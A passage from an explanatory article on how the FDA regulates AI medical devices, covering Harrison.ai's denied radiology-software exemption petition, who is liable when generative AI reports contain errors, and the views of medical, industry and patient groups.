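Lenz writes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before. Its guidance on premarket approval and De Novo applications allows data gathered after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, while the proposals for testing before sale seem to fit existing procedures.

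A pilot program called TEMPO goes further for some digital health products. MedTech Dive reports that it allows companies to collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone.

### Harrison.ai's petition for an exemption

Harrison.ai had already asked the FDA to do much of its review of radiology software after the software goes on sale. Rubrum Advising filed the petition on the company's behalf on October 22, 2025, and the agency published it on December 29, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

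The petition covered four types of software, including programs that assess possible cancers and programs that move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* explains that a company with at least one cleared product could have launched a similar one without another 510(k) application.

The company would have had to monitor the new product, disclose information about it and train its users. Harrison.ai emphasized in its press release, *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access to innovative radiology AI*, that the products would have remained Class II devices, subject to audits, injury reports and recalls. It argued that patients would gain access to new software without losing important safeguards. The proposal could have spared companies many 510(k) submissions, since the FDA cleared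 at least 255 radiology AI devices through that process in 2025.

The RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that companies could use the exemption for entirely new products, including software with a new design or new sources of training data, and not just for small changes to existing ones. The society also pointed out that there had been relatively few clinical trials that tested AI devices by following new patients.

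The American College of Radiology asked the FDA to impose conditions if it went ahead with the exemption. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*, the college wanted fewer companies and devices to qualify and users to have suitable clinical training. It also asked for more transparency about the products and a way for the FDA to see which companies were using the exemption and whether they complied.

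The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. It wrote to Rubrum that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the methods used to develop the cleared device (AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). For example, a company that has built a good detector of brain bleeds has not shown that it can build a good detector of lung nodules. The agency also cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

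The denial is consistent with the discussion paper published four and a half months later. Harrison.ai wanted some products to go on sale without an application, while the FDA is now asking whether it could review an application and accept a less certain answer. But if the limits of monitoring justified the denial, supporters of the new idea will have to explain how they would overcome those limits.

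### Who is accountable for errors

Suppose a generative AI tool drafts a report that misses a lung cancer because of an update to its foundation model, and a radiologist signs the report. The model's developer, the device maker, the hospital and the radiologist each had some chance to prevent the error.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. Their main argument, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, is that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. A radiologist can check a draft report against the X-ray, but cannot examine the model or test it on thousands of other patients.

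The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, told the FDA in an earlier consultation that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff and technology to manage complex AI systems, 24x7 reported. If the FDA relied on every hospital to monitor its own tools, these hospitals might have to do without them or use them with little checking.

But device makers cannot do all the monitoring. Dreyer told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that his hospital group had 2,000 scanners and that "none of them are the same" (MedTech Dive). A tool's performance may fall at one hospital for local reasons, and only the hospital has the follow-up records that show which cancers the tool missed. The American College of Radiology proposes a program to accredit practices for how they manage AI, as existing programs do for scanning equipment. Owens would make vendors responsible for keeping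 their products working well, and hospitals responsible for vetting the products and using them properly.

The FDA can require a device maker to test and monitor its product, but courts usually decide who compensates an injured patient, under state malpractice and product liability law. Clinical groups told the Department of Health and Human Services in 2026 that unclear liability was a barrier to using AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Doctors have the strongest case for shifting responsibility to developers when a careful doctor could not have caught the error, and a weaker one when they signed an obviously wrong draft without looking at the scan.

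A device that reads images fully autonomously would raise another legal problem, because states license doctors while the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

### What doctors, companies and patients want

The American Medical Association responded to the paper by calling for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. At the 2024 advisory meeting, the association had recommended continuing validation, so that doctors would not have to rely on a test of an old version. Continuing validation is expensive because each round needs new cases and experts to judge the results.

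Device makers also want rules based on risk, but they mean something different by it. AdvaMed (2026), their trade association, told another federal office in February that the FDA should keep its existing approach and adapt it to new technology when necessary. The Chamber similarly warns against letting the two axes become a new classification system. Keeping the existing approach would spare companies from learning a second set of rules. The FDA replies that methods designed for software with fixed outputs may not suit generative devices, so the old approach could fail to test for important errors.

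The American College of Radiology urged the FDA to regulate these devices through "contextual risk controls" and clinical monitoring (Targeted News Service). The argument for considering context is that the same draft report is safer when used by a chest radiologist than by a family doctor who cannot read the X-ray. But a manufacturer may be unable to control who uses its product after the sale, and small hospitals may struggle to provide the monitoring.

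Some companies are holding back until the FDA decides. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many developers were focusing on administrative tools that do not need authorization because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical.

Patient groups have asked for protection that covers more than products sold as medical devices. The National Health Council, a coalition that includes leading patient organizations, told the FDA in 2025 that AI rules must put patient safety, consistent performance and public trust first. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, even those not marketed for health. His strongest point is that a wrong answer can hurt a patient whatever the maker intended.

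The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", a category that depends on intended use. Covering every chatbot that patients consult about their health would probably require Congress to change the law. It would also have the FDA regulating products that people use mostly for other things.
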